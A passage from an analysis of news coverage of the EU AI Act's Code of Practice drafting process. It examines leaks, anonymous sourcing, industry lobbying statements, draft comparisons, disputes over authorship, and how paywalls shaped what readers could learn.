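Readers can't weigh the motive behind a leak. Someone at a company may have described the June draft to MLex because the company disliked it and wanted others to object. An official may have done so to show that the Commission was listening to its critics. Each would have emphasised different clauses, and Bertuzzi's opening doesn't indicate who the source was. The US letter was even harder to assess, because outlets disagreed on what the Americans had asked for and none of them published the text. By contrast, Fortune printed the legislators' letter in full, so anyone could check the headline against it.

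Campaigners supplied most of what the public knew about how the meetings worked, because they had been in the working groups and wanted people to know what happened there. But Corporate Europe Observatory also relied on anonymous participants, so a reader can't tell whether an unnamed critic belongs to one of the organisations already quoted by name, or whether the person attended the meeting in question or heard about it afterwards.

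The Chatham House Rule also barred participants in provider workshops from telling reporters which company had asked for which change.

Industry groups stated their objections openly but were vague about what they had gained. In March CCIA told Kroet that the third draft had made only "limited progress" from a "highly problematic" predecessor, and complained about "burdensome external risk assessments". DOT Europe, another lobby group, conceded in the same article that the draft "has been somewhat improved", but did not say how. Neither mentioned the narrower checks on third-party datasets, which several companies had asked for in writing. Lobbyists have no duty to publicise such gains, but a reporter who relied on their statements would not have learned what industry had won.

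Companies also got attention, though they were nobody's main source. All five full reports from July mention that companies wanted parts of the AI Act delayed. The letter from European chief executives asking for a two-year pause became standard background, although it was about the Act and had little to do with the Code's requirements. Three of the five reports also mention the charge that industry had weakened the Code.

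### The public documents

Much of what reporters needed was public, since the European Commission published all three drafts on its website. Among the 14 full reports, only Fortune's compared them. Meyer traced how the chairs had treated disinformation, manipulation and discrimination in all three, so readers could check the legislators' complaint against the text. In the trade press, Music Business Worldwide's *European Union’s latest draft AI Code of Practice renders copyright ‘meaningless’* also compared drafts on one point, the publication of copyright policies, alongside a statement from a coalition of rightsholders.

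Other reporters let the parties describe the changes, which is quicker on publication day, but each party had a reason to be selective. CDT told Euronews in March that risks to fundamental rights "would remain optional", while DOT Europe complained in the same article that outside assessment "remains" mandatory. Comparing the drafts would have shown that both statements left out a change, because assessing the risk of discrimination had been mandatory in December and the chairs had since made outside assessment stricter.

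Some of the companies' requests were public too. Corporate Europe Observatory opened its investigation with a paper it called confidential, in which Meta described the second draft as "regulatory overreach". Anyone can read similar papers in the German parliament's lobby register. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a provider asked for "less prescriptive" measures, and in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google warned of "possibly dangerous rules". None of the 14 reports cites the register. Reporters could not have learned from it what companies said in the workshops, but they could have used it to compare requests with results as early as March.

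Outlets disagreed about who was writing the Code. Volpicelli and colleagues wrote in Bloomberg that it was "being drafted by tech firms, copyright holders, and civil society representatives". De La Feld credited the AI Office, and Agence Europe credited "the four expert groups that make up the AI Office". Heise and Dawn correctly named independent experts. The disagreement matters for a claim of capture. If technology firms helped write the Code, as Bloomberg's readers would have thought, their influence needs no further explanation, whereas if the AI Office wrote it, the Commission made every concession itself.

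### What subscribers could read

Eleven of the 24 reports, and five of the seven leak stories, appeared in the subscription services MLex and Agence Europe. MLex advertises with the line "Know what others in the room don't". Its reporting on the June draft was therefore most useful to readers who could pay for it, such as companies and their law firms. An authors' association without a subscription could learn from the opening sentences that a new draft existed, but could not read the rest of Bertuzzi's report.

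The arrangement has some merit, because subscribers paid for a reporter to follow a dull process for ten months, and free outlets did little of this work. Bertuzzi's findings eventually reached other people through legal newsletters and legislators' questions to the Commission, but those who repeated them could add nothing about where they came from.

Paywalls can also leave readers with different versions of a story. Bloomberg's page for its article on the US letter shows non-subscribers only two paragraphs. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald ran the whole article free on 26 April. But Bloomberg's page has a time stamp about six hours later and a "(3)" in the headline, which news agencies use to number updates. People who read the free copy could not tell what the reporters had since added or corrected.
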